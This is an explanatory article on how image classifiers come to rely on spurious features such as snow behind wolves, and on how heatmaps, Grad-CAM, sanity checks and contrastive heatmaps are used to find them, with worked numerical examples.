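# Visual and contrastive explanations for finding spurious features in vision models, and how people read them

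## What is a spurious feature, and what is a visual explanation?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as "wolf" and "husky". Training adjusts the program until its answers match the labels on a set of example pictures. The program can learn any pattern that helps it match the labels, even one that has nothing to do with the animal. Visual explanations are images that people compute or collect from a trained classifier to find out which patterns it uses.

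The standard example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced an explanation method called LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow, or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. They made the classifier flawed on purpose, to test whether people would detect the fault.

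The same fault also arises by accident. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) mention a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. They complain that separate research communities study the problem under different names, including shortcut learning, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but relied on signals unrelated to the sums.

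### Correlated, spurious and harmful features

The most useful definitions for images come from *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022), which describes a search for such faults in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Hummingbirds visit bird feeders, but many feeders hang empty. A feeder is therefore a *correlated feature* of the class "hummingbird", meaning that it often appears with the bird but does not imply that the bird is present. This definition does not involve a classifier. The feeder becomes a *spurious feature* when a classifier uses it as evidence for "hummingbird". It becomes a *harmful spurious feature* when the feeder alone, with no hummingbird in the picture, is enough to make the classifier answer "hummingbird".

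Some spurious features are harmless. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that people also use context to become more certain of what they see, and a classifier that is slightly more confident about a hummingbird near a feeder may never make a mistake because of it. But feeders do cause mistakes in ImageNet classifiers. Only about 15% of the hummingbird training pictures show a feeder, and another 15% show part of one, yet the researchers found real photographs of feeders without hummingbirds that four different classifiers all labelled "hummingbird".

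Harmful spurious features take two forms. In a *spurious class extension*, the classifier assigns a class to pictures that do not contain its object. It labels empty feeders "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car", and eucalyptus leaves "koala". In a *spurious shared feature*, two classes share a feature, but the classifier treats it as evidence for one of them. Jets of water appear in pictures of fireboats and of fountains, but more often in the fireboat pictures, so the classifier labels many fountains "fireboat". One feature can cause both kinds of error. The classifier also labels a bee on a hummingbird feeder "hummingbird", although "bee" is one of its classes.

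Snow behind a husky is a spurious feature, like the water jet. Huskies and wolves can both stand in snow, but in the training pictures only wolves did. The snow is harmful because it leads the model to classify the husky as a wolf.

Some definitions describe only the data, not the classifier. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye et al., 2024) defines a spurious correlation as an association between a class label and an attribute that does not itself predict the label and can appear in several classes. A network may train on such data and still ignore the attribute, which is why Neuhaus and colleagues distinguish "correlated" from "spurious". Counting photographs can reveal a correlation, but finding out whether a classifier uses it requires examining the classifier.

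### Why test accuracy misses the problem

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of correct answers on pictures held back from training. These test pictures tend to come from the same source as the training pictures, so they often carry the same spurious correlations, as Delzer and Bender note. Accuracy then stays high until someone uses the model elsewhere.

Suppose a test set has 50 wolves, 48 of them in snow, and 50 huskies, 2 of them in snow. A classifier that labels every picture with snow "wolf" and every other picture "husky" gets 96 of the 100 right. If another classifier has learned to tell the animals apart but misclassifies six difficult pictures, it gets 94 right, so a developer who chooses by accuracy will pick the snow detector.

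Ribeiro and colleagues report a real case of this kind, with text instead of images. A classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94.0% accuracy on the usual test set. A second version, trained after they removed many words that would not carry over to other texts, scored 88.6%. But on a separate collection of documents about religion, the cleaned version scored 69.0% and the original 57.3%.

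For a class extension, the test set may contain no relevant picture. ImageNet's 1,000 classes do not include bird feeders, so test accuracy does not count the empty feeders that a model would label "hummingbird". Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that monitoring test performance cannot detect this fault. Errors from shared features do count, such as a fountain labelled "fireboat", but they are easy to miss in an average over all classes. Spurious features can also raise accuracy. When the researchers cancelled the contribution of the spurious features they had found in one network, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. They regard part of that loss as a good sign, because for classes such as "puck" the object often lies outside the cropped test picture, and the network had been getting the answer from the surroundings.

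One remedy is to divide the test pictures into groups, such as huskies in snow and huskies without snow, and report the accuracy on the worst group. The snow detector in the invented example would score zero. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, applied this measure to 194 vision-language models, which classify a picture by finding the text description that fits it best. One of their tests uses composite images in which a city car or a country car stands on a city or country background, next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow. That makes eight groups. Three of the models had nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet and very different results on the worst group:

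| ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group of car images |
|---|---|
| 85.0% | 73.6% |
| 83.1% | 86.4% |
| 83.0% | 31.2% |

Larger models did no better on this test. The rank correlation between a model's size and its worst-group accuracy was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero, while the correlation with the amount of training data was 0.41. So the problem is not limited to the small classifiers on which researchers first studied it. However, measuring worst-group accuracy requires someone to already suspect the background and sort the test pictures by it. Visual explanations are supposed to help when nobody yet suspects that a model relies on a background feature such as snow.

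### Four kinds of visual explanation

Some explanation methods, LIME among them, treat the classifier as a closed box: they alter the picture and record how the output changes. Others draw on quantities inside the classifier. In a typical image network, a picture passes through a series of layers, and each layer produces a stack of *feature maps*: grids of numbers that record where in the picture some pattern occurs and how strongly. Near the end, the network condenses these maps into a list of feature values and computes a raw score for every class, the *logit*. For a picture $x$ and a class $k$, Neuhaus and colleagues write it as

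$$f_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x) + b_k$$

Here $\phi_j(x)$ is the value of feature $j$, $w_{kj}$ is the weight of that feature for class $k$, and $b_k$ is a constant. The model predicts the class with the highest logit. If some features take high values where there is snow, and their weights are larger for "wolf" than for "husky", then snow shifts the prediction toward "wolf". Ribeiro and colleagues built their bad classifier in much this way, taking features from an early layer of Google's pretrained Inception network and training only the weights on those features.

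Now take the photograph of a husky in snow that the classifier labels "wolf". Each kind of explanation addresses a different question about it.

| Explanation | Question | Expected result if snow decides |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Why "wolf"? | Strong colour over the snow |
| Contrastive heatmap | Why "wolf" rather than "husky"? | Colour over the snow, and little over fur that counts equally for both classes |
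| Counterfactual image | What would have to change for the answer to be "husky"? | The same dog on grass or bare ground |
| Example set | Which other pictures contain what raised the "wolf" score? | Snowy scenes, whatever animal is in them |

A *heatmap*, also called a saliency map, colours the regions of a picture by their computed importance for a class score. It shows where the important regions are, but the viewer has to work out which of their properties matter. *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (AlRegib and Prabhushankar, 2022) illustrates this with a spoonbill, a pink wading bird. The heatmap covers the bird's head and body, and a person then has to recognise a flat beak and a round pink body there. This step is harder in the wolf picture, because a heatmap that highlights the bottom edge is equally consistent with a classifier that uses snow and one that uses any bright ground.

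The idea behind the *contrastive heatmap* comes from philosophy and psychology. Miller (2017) surveys that work in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* and reports that people who ask why something happened nearly always want to know why it happened rather than something else, even when they don't state the alternative. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but a poor answer to why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot explains both. A contrast also leaves less to explain. Six legs are enough to explain why a picture got the label "beetle" rather than "spider", although having six legs does not make something a beetle.

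The alternative in such a question is called the *contrast class*, and the result depends on it. When Prabhushankar and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, asked why a network's answer was "spoonbill" rather than "flamingo", the highlighted region moved to the neck. Flamingos are also pink, but their necks are S-shaped. By the same logic, a contrastive question could hide the classifier's use of snow in the wolf picture. If the classifier also had a polar bear class and treated snow as equally good evidence for it, the heatmap for "why wolf rather than polar bear?" would not highlight the snow.

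A *counterfactual image* is the picture changed as little as possible to get a different answer from the model. It is easy to confuse with a contrast, partly because some authors use the word "counterfactual" for both. Miller distinguishes a contrast class, which is another outcome ("husky"), from a counterfactual, which changes a possible cause (no snow).

An *example set* shows several pictures instead of one, and the viewer has to notice what they have in common. Neuhaus and colleagues broke the "hummingbird" score into components and found the training pictures in which each component was largest. For one component, those pictures consistently showed a feeder.

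### Faithful, understood, correctly judged

An explanation can fail in three ways. It may misdescribe the model. It may describe the model accurately but leave the viewer with a wrong idea of it. Or the viewer may understand exactly what the model does but misjudge whether that is a fault.

*Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches what drives the model's output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either quality without the other. They suggest that the worst case may be a plausible but unfaithful explanation, such as when a judge believes a false account of why a program expects a defendant to reoffend.

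Even the husky heatmap is open to this doubt. LIME measures the importance of a patch by hiding it and recording how the output changes, and it often hides a patch by painting it in its average colour. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, observe that a patch of snow painted this way turns off-white and still looks like snow. In their test, an Inception network gave a husky photograph an 83% probability of being an "Eskimo dog". The probability was still 77% when all patches but one were painted in their average colours, but it fell to 9% when those patches were painted black, and "Siberian husky" became the top prediction. The test used a different model from the wolf classifier, so it does not prove the original heatmap wrong. But the best evidence that the wolf classifier used snow is its behaviour on the 60 further photographs, which does not depend on a heatmap.

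Understanding a model is also different from being able to judge it, and *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal argument for why. Chen and colleagues distinguish the correct answer for a picture, the model's answer, and whether the two differ. An explanation computed from the model alone can help a person predict the model's answer. But once the person has seen that answer, the explanation can't help them tell whether it is correct unless they also know something about the subject. The proof assumes that the model's answer is already the best guess the model can offer. They give the example of an alien who reads no human language. If an explanation highlights "basketball" in an article, the alien can learn that this string of symbols goes with the label "sports", but not whether it should. On their account, debugging works because developers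 already know the right answers. A heatmap of a wolf picture may only highlight the snow, but someone who knows that a wolf is still a wolf on grass can conclude from it that the model is broken.

Better explanation methods would not close this gap. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a highly accurate model only describes the model. It does not distinguish features that reflect how the world works from features that happen to predict well in the training data. Their subject is scientific discovery, but the argument also applies to snow and feeders. The missing premise has to come from established theory, comparable cases or an experiment on the thing itself.

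Researchers disagree about what "spurious" means. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without a causal link. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers and found only 12 that used a causal definition. The others objected to a correlation because it would not hold on new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), could do harm (80) or was not what a person would use (53), and some gave several of these reasons. All four reasons depend on what somebody wants the model to do. For example, Bell and Wang show a typical picture from ImageNet's class for the tench, a freshwater fish, in which an angler holds up a catch. The angler counts as spurious because the list of classes includes "tench" but not "angler".

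Subject knowledge can also be wrong or incomplete. Chen and colleagues describe a model for detecting fake hotel reviews that gave weight to the word "Chicago". The word carried some information because the fake reviews in that dataset were about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay are less likely to mention a particular street or neighbourhood. Most people would still dismiss a city name as irrelevant. Highlighting the word also can't show whether the bare city name would be informative in reviews of Boston hotels.

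## How does a heatmap decide which regions to highlight?

An attribution method computes an importance score for each pixel or region of a picture, and a colour scale turns the scores into a heatmap overlay. All attribution methods work with a classifier, a picture $x$ and the logit $f_k(x)$ of a class $k$, but they define importance differently. Some measure how the logit changes when a pixel changes slightly, some measure how far it falls when part of the picture is removed, and some divide it among the regions. Two methods can therefore produce different heatmaps for the same prediction even when both are computed correctly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (identical rankings would give 1).

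### Input gradient and SmoothGrad

The simplest method is the *input gradient*, the rate at which the logit changes when one pixel gets slightly brighter and the others stay fixed:

$$M_k(x) = \frac{\partial f_k(x)}{\partial x}$$

If making a pixel 0.01 brighter raises the "wolf" logit by 0.02, that pixel's gradient is 2. Backpropagation computes the gradients of all pixels at once by working backwards through the network from the logit to the picture.

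Gradient maps tend to look like scattered speckle. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found one likely reason. They altered a photograph so slightly that a person could not see the difference, and the network went on classifying it correctly, but the gradients of a single pixel swung sharply. Their method, SmoothGrad, averages out these swings. It makes $n$ copies of the picture, adds different random noise $\varepsilon_i$ to each, and takes the mean of the gradient maps:

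$$\hat M_k(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_k(x+\varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the clearest maps, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye because nobody knew what the correct maps were. They also left open the possibility that the speckle accurately shows the network relying on scattered pixels.

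### Integrated Gradients

A gradient can also miss an important feature. Suppose snow raises the "wolf" logit, but only up to a limit. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the amounts of snow in the two bottom corners, each between 0 and 1, and let snow add $2\min(1, s_1+s_2)$ to the logit. When both corners are full, the snow adds 2 to the logit, but removing a little of it changes nothing, so the gradient is zero in both corners. This problem is called saturation.

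*Integrated Gradients* deals with it by starting from a *baseline* picture $\bar x$, usually all black, and fading it into the real picture while adding up the gradients along the way. Pixel $i$ receives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i-\bar x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_k(\bar x+t(x-\bar x))}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In the snow example, with no snow as the baseline, each corner has a gradient of 2 during the first half of the fade and 0 during the second half. Each corner therefore gets a score of 1, and together they account for the full 2. In general, the scores of all pixels add up to the logit for the picture minus the logit for the baseline, as Sundararajan and Taly (2018) explain in *A Note About*.

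A pixel with the same value in the picture and in the baseline always scores zero, however the network uses it, because its score is multiplied by the difference $x_i-\bar x_i$. For example, Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black counts as zero, a method that multiplies by the pixel values will never highlight a black ball on a white background. With a black baseline, the difference is also larger for bright snow than for dark fur, so snow can look more important partly because it is white.

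### Occlusion and relevance propagation

*Occlusion* requires no gradients. It covers a patch $P$, runs the classifier again on the altered picture $x_{\setminus P}$, and records how far the logit falls:

$$O_k(P) = f_k(x) - f_k(x_{\setminus P})$$

Repeating this for every patch gives the heatmap, so a grid of 14 by 14 patches takes 196 extra runs. The result depends on what covers the patch. In Sokol and Flach's husky example, snow painted over with its average colour still looked like snow. Occlusion also misses a feature when another can replace it. In the saturated example, covering either snowy corner alone leaves the logit unchanged, so both corners score zero, but covering both together lowers it by 2.

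Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions. Integrated Gradients needs a baseline, and occlusion needs something to fill the removed region. They recommend publishing these choices along with the heatmap.

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* starts with the logit and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. Under a common rule, described by Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, unit $i$ in one layer receives

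$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{c_{ij}}{c_j}\,R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$ in the layer above. The input $c_{ij}$ from unit $i$ to unit $j$ is the activation of unit $i$ times the weight between them, or zero if that weight is negative, and $c_j$ is the sum of these inputs over all $i$. If a unit with relevance 8 gets inputs of 3 and 1 from two units, the first of those units receives a relevance of 6 and the second receives 2. Each unit passes on all of its relevance, so the pixel scores add up to the logit. However, Gu and colleagues found that the resulting maps hardly differed from one class to another.

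### Grad-CAM, with a worked example

Grad-CAM works with the feature maps near the end of the network instead of with pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose the last convolutional layer because its maps respond to meaningful things such as parts of objects but are still laid out like the picture. Their method has two steps. For each feature map $A^j$, it first averages the gradient of the class score over all $Z$ cells of the map, which gives the map's weight for class $k$:

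$$\alpha_{kj} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial A^j_{uv}}$$

Then it adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative totals with zero:

$$L_k = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_j \alpha_{kj}A^j\Big)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because the cells with those values probably belong to other classes. When they kept the negative values, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the class in question.

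Take a picture of a husky in snow, divided into four cells. The dog is in the top half, with its head at the top right, and snow covers the bottom half. An invented network has three feature maps:

| Feature map | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Weight for "wolf" | Weight for "husky" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Muzzle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
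| Snow | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The network multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and takes the average over the four cells as the score. The gradient of the score is then a quarter of the weight in every cell, so Grad-CAM's weights for "wolf" are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.5. The factor of a quarter disappears once software rescales the colours, so the weights in the table can stand in for them:

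$$L_{\text{wolf}} = \begin{bmatrix}3 & 4\\ 2 & 2\end{bmatrix}, \qquad L_{\text{husky}} = \begin{bmatrix}3 & 4.5\\ 0 & 0\end{bmatrix}$$

The score for "wolf" is $(3+4+2+2)/4 = 2.75$, and the score for "husky" is $(3+4.5)/4 = 1.875$. The network predicts "wolf", and the wolf map peaks on the dog's head. A developer would probably conclude from this map that the network used the dog's face and confused it with a wolf's.

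But without the snow, "wolf" would score only 1.75 and "husky" would win. The map is still correct as a breakdown of the "wolf" score, 7/11 of which comes from the two animal cells.

### What the colours leave out

A heatmap marks a region without showing whether its colour, shape or texture matters. The feature maps in the invented network are labelled, but a real network has hundreds of unlabelled ones. Grad-CAM adds these maps together, so the heatmap no longer shows the separate properties. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 user studies, counts this among the basic limits of heatmaps, which show where a model attends but not what it does with the information.

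The colours also don't show whether the answer depends on a region. In the invented network, suppose that covering a cell sets all its features to zero:

| Covered cells | "Wolf" score | "Husky" score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 | 1.875 | Wolf |
| Top right (head) | 1.75 | 0.75 | Wolf |
| Bottom left (snow) | 2.25 | 1.875 | Wolf |
| Both bottom cells (snow) | 1.75 | 1.875 | Husky |

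Covering the hottest cell, the head, doesn't change the answer. It increases the lead of "wolf" from 0.875 to 1, because the head added more to the "husky" score than to the "wolf" score. Covering one of the snow cells doesn't change the answer either, but covering both does. The wolf map doesn't show which of these changes would alter the answer.

This network is unusually easy to explain because the cells' contributions add up. In other networks, two regions may be interchangeable, like the corners in the saturated example, or they may count only in combination. If a network adds 2 to the "wolf" logit when it detects both fur and snow, and nothing when it detects only one, then covering either removes the whole 2. Occlusion therefore assigns 2 to the fur and 2 to the snow, although together they contributed only 2. A map with one number per region can't show that the effect depends on both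 being present.

Grad-CAM also hides evidence against a class. If snow had a weight of −1 for "husky" instead of 0, the bottom cells of the husky map would be −1, and Grad-CAM would replace them with 0. The map would look the same whether snow had no effect on the "husky" score or lowered it.

### Colour scales, layers and upsampling

The same numbers can produce quite different pictures. One common way to colour a map is to stretch it so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. The wolf map then turns into

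$$\begin{bmatrix}0.5 & 1\\ 0 & 0\end{bmatrix}$$

and the snow gets the colour of a region that contributed nothing. Dividing by the maximum instead keeps the snow at half strength. For a developer hunting for spurious features, that choice could decide whether the fault is visible at all.

Stretching also removes the overall size of the scores. Sundararajan and Taly point out that replacing a network's weights with random ones makes the Integrated Gradients scores for the original class add up to almost zero, yet the stretched map looks as vivid as before. For the same reason, the same red can stand for different amounts in different pictures.

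Many methods produce negative values, which can be displayed separately or stripped of their sign. Smilkov and colleagues found that signs were informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. For photographs they got clearer maps without them, possibly because the sign often depends on the lighting. For example, a dark ball on a bright background gives a negative gradient, while a white ball on a dark background gives a positive one. They also cap the most extreme values, at about the 99th percentile, because a few very large ones can leave the rest of the map almost black. The meaning of the colours varies too. In the first figure of the Grad-CAM paper, evidence for the class is red in the Grad-CAM panels but blue in the occlusion panels.

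Grad-CAM also requires choosing a layer and a way to enlarge the map. Selvaraju and colleagues report that maps from earlier layers separate classes much less well. In the VGG-16 network, the last convolutional layer gives a grid of only 14 by 14 cells, so each cell stands for a square of 16 by 16 pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide. Software usually fills in the pixels by blending neighbouring values. In the wolf map, the point halfway between the head (4) and the snow below it (2) gets a 3, the same as the dog's fur. This blending creates a smooth outline that looks precise but doesn't trace anything the network detected.

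### Do heatmaps depend on what the model learned?

A heatmap that neatly outlines a bird may get its shape from the photograph alone, since edge-detection software can outline a bird without any classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that some heatmaps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector. As a test, they proposed replacing the classifier's learned weights with random ones and computing the heatmap again. The learned weights hold everything the classifier got from training, so a heatmap that explains the trained classifier should change.

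Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of an Inception network in 17 steps, from the output layer down to the first layer, and compared the maps after each step. The input gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. *Guided backpropagation*, a version of the input gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same maps throughout. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Selvaraju and colleagues had introduced Guided Grad-CAM to show fine detail, such as the stripes that distinguish a tiger cat.

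With Integrated Gradients, the outline of the bird was still visible after several steps of randomisation, and a rank correlation that ignored signs stayed high. When Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit when applied to them. The researchers concluded that methods that fail such tests are unsuitable for debugging a model.

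#### Objections to the test

Sundararajan and Taly, who helped invent Integrated Gradients, responded to an earlier version of this work. They attributed the high correlation on handwritten digits to how the researchers had compared the maps. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a digit image are black. With a black baseline, these pixels all score zero in both maps, so two otherwise unrelated maps appear correlated.

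Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of pictures can also affect the result of a sanity check. If a picture contains a single object, the heatmaps for a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it, and the trained network may be right to depend on it. They therefore placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a chosen group of classes. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained one. Their evidence is mainly example maps, but it shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned.

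Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the test can't rank methods, which is the main objection to it. Their first argument concerns SSIM, a popular measure of the similarity between two images. Its formula includes the covariance of the two images, which is about zero for unrelated random noise. A method that produced only noise would therefore get an almost perfect result on the test, and a speckled gradient map benefits in the same way.

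Their other argument is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network as it was. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, so an accurate map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Strong signals from the early layers also tend to stay dominant. By a formula Binder and colleagues derive, if one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size, random weights let the weaker group outweigh a positive contribution from the stronger one only about 3% of the time. Some networks also have connections that skip layers. When the researchers randomised single layers of one such network, ResNet-34, its logits still correlated clearly with the original ones. A faithful heatmap of that network should therefore stay partly the same, which would lower its score on the test.

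Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test with one that blurs the regions each method ranked highest and measures how far the classifier's output falls. In the blurring test, guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation clearly beat the input gradient and Integrated Gradients. They acknowledge that blurred pictures are unnatural too, so this comparison isn't decisive. Some of them also helped to invent relevance propagation, but their case against using the randomisation test to rank methods rests mostly on mathematics that anyone can check. They accept the basic idea of Adebayo and colleagues, and would keep the test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomising the model affects the map at all.

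#### How researchers use the test now

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test with two new versions. The first averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the picture before comparing. Instead of similarity, the second measures how much more complex a map becomes, using entropy, once the whole network is random. The second version ranked guided backpropagation above the input gradient and SmoothGrad, the opposite of the 2018 result. In some settings, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad even ranked slightly below a map of random values. No method ranked best across all the networks and datasets.

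The heatmaps from all ten methods changed to some degree, so by the yes-or-no standard every method passes, including guided backpropagation. The check gives good reason to reject a heatmap that fails, but it doesn't establish that the others would reveal a planted feature.

Researchers still run the test in 2026, but they are more cautious about how they measure similarity. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it only as a complementary diagnostic, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' objections. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which tests a medical imaging network that produces its own heatmaps, the result depends heavily on the measure. After full randomisation, the new maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the old ones, which looks like a clear failure of the test, but the most important tenth of the regions overlapped by only 0.109, close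 to the 0.10 expected by chance.

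## How does a contrastive heatmap show why one class beat another?

Most contrastive heatmap methods start with ordinary heatmaps or gradients for both classes and remove what the two have in common. In the invented network, Grad-CAM's maps for "wolf" and "husky" both peaked on the dog's head, although the network chose "wolf" because of the snow. A developer comparing the two maps would learn little about why "wolf" won.

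### How often do two classes get the same heatmap?

In *CASE*, a paper named after their own contrastive method, Williamson, Dwyer and Ji (2025) measured how often heatmaps for two classes highlight the same pixels. They sampled 1,000 validation images for each network and dataset, kept those that the network classified correctly, and computed heatmaps for the network's top two classes. They then took the top 5% of pixels in each map and counted how many appeared in both. A method passed if its median overlap was significantly below 50%. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM failed on three of four networks, and four variants that weight the feature maps differently did somewhat better or no better.

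| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Ablation-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| LayerCAM | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Score-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| CASE | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Every method passed on DenseNet at the last convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 feature maps are active for a typical class. When Williamson and colleagues moved to the final normalisation layer, where nearly all feature maps are active, every method except Score-CAM and CASE failed on DenseNet too.

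A fail in this table means only that the data did not contradict the test's starting assumption, which is that the median overlap is at least 50%. That assumption may still be false. For Grad-CAM on ConvNeXt, the p-value was 0.87, which doesn't settle whether the median is below 50%. On ResNet and VGG, it rounded to 1, which in a one-sided test means the overlaps were mostly above 50%, so the evidence of heavy overlap is much stronger for those two networks.

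Heavy overlap isn't always a fault, either. A network's first and second choices are often similar classes, and similar classes can share evidence. In the invented network, the head is the hottest quarter of the picture for both "wolf" and "husky", so these regions overlap completely even though both maps are correct. Williamson and colleagues say that maps for a terrier and a poodle should differ less than maps for an airplane and a barbell, but their test applies the same 50% limit to every pair. In one of their examples, Grad-CAM highlights nearly the same region for "electric guitar" and "stage". This may be a failure of Grad-CAM, or it may accurately show that the network treats guitars as evidence for "stage", which would make the guitar a spurious feature.

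Passing proves little by itself, since two maps of unrelated random noise would share only about 5% of their top pixels.

### From "not a zebra" to "rather than a husky"

The earliest contrastive method covered here builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, whose maps hardly changed from class to class. According to Gu and colleagues, this happens because relevance can flow back only through units that were active for the picture, and those units are the same whichever class it starts from. The amounts of relevance differ a little between classes, but the pattern of the map stays the same.

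Their remedy, from 2018, is to compute a second map for all the other classes. To explain "zebra", they divide the zebra score equally among the other classes, propagate it back to the pixels, and subtract the result from the zebra map, setting negative values to zero. Both maps distribute the same total, so neither needs rescaling before the subtraction. For photographs containing both zebras and elephants, the ordinary maps showed both animals whichever class they were meant to explain, while the contrastive maps showed only the animal being explained.

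The measured gains varied by network. Gu and colleagues covered a 9-by-9-pixel patch at the hottest point of each map and recorded how far the class score fell. The contrastive map increased the drop from 0.162 to 0.209 on AlexNet, but only from 0.371 to 0.384 on VGG16, where guided backpropagation reached 0.448. Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that similar classes still get similar maps. A likely reason is that, with 1,000 classes, "husky" receives only 1/999 of the score in the "not wolf" map, so the features that separate a wolf from a husky hardly affect the result.

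*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* replaced "everything else" with a single class. To ask why the answer was "wolf" rather than "husky", the method pretends that "husky" is the correct label and computes the training loss, $-\log p_{\text{husky}}$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives a class. It then feeds the gradient of this loss into Grad-CAM in place of the gradient of the "wolf" score. In a network with only these two classes, the gradient for a feature map $A^j$ works out as

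$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_{\text{husky}})}{\partial A^j} = p_{\text{wolf}}\left(\frac{\partial f_{\text{wolf}}}{\partial A^j}-\frac{\partial f_{\text{husky}}}{\partial A^j}\right)$$

Apart from the factor in front, this is Grad-CAM applied to the difference between the two logits. With more than two classes, the formula also includes the other classes, each weighted by its probability.

In the invented network, the weights for fur, muzzle and snow are 3, 1 and 2 for "wolf", and 3, 1.5 and 0 for "husky". Subtracting them leaves 0, −0.5 and 2, which gives the map

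$$L_{\text{wolf}-\text{husky}} = \begin{bmatrix}0 & -0.5\\ 2 & 2\end{bmatrix}$$

The fur's contributions to "wolf" and "husky" cancel out, the muzzle favors "husky", and only the snow still favors "wolf". The four cells average 0.875, exactly the lead of "wolf" over "husky". The map also predicts what happened when parts of the picture were covered. Hiding the head increased that lead, and hiding both snow cells changed the answer to "husky".

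The examples in the 2020 paper work the same way on real networks. For a bull mastiff, the contrast with a boxer highlights the snout, and for a convertible, the contrast with a coupé highlights the roof. But most contrasts are useless, because most of the 999 possible contrast classes for an ImageNet picture produce the same map. For the bull mastiff, the contrasts with a golf ball and a minibus both highlight the dog's face. If the contrast class is the predicted class itself, the map highlights whatever keeps the network from being fully confident, such as a cat in the same photograph.

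### Multiplying maps and grouping classes

Subtraction is not the only way to combine two classes. Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, multiply three maps:

$$D = a_{\text{wolf}}\cdot\big(\max a_{\text{husky}} - a_{\text{husky}}\big)\cdot a_{\text{conf}}$$

The first factor is an ordinary heatmap for the predicted class. The second is the heatmap for the contrast class with its values inverted, so it is high where the contrast class has little support. The third shows which regions make the classifier confident. The simplest measure of confidence is the highest probability in the output, but the best results came from a separate network trained to predict how hard an image is to classify.

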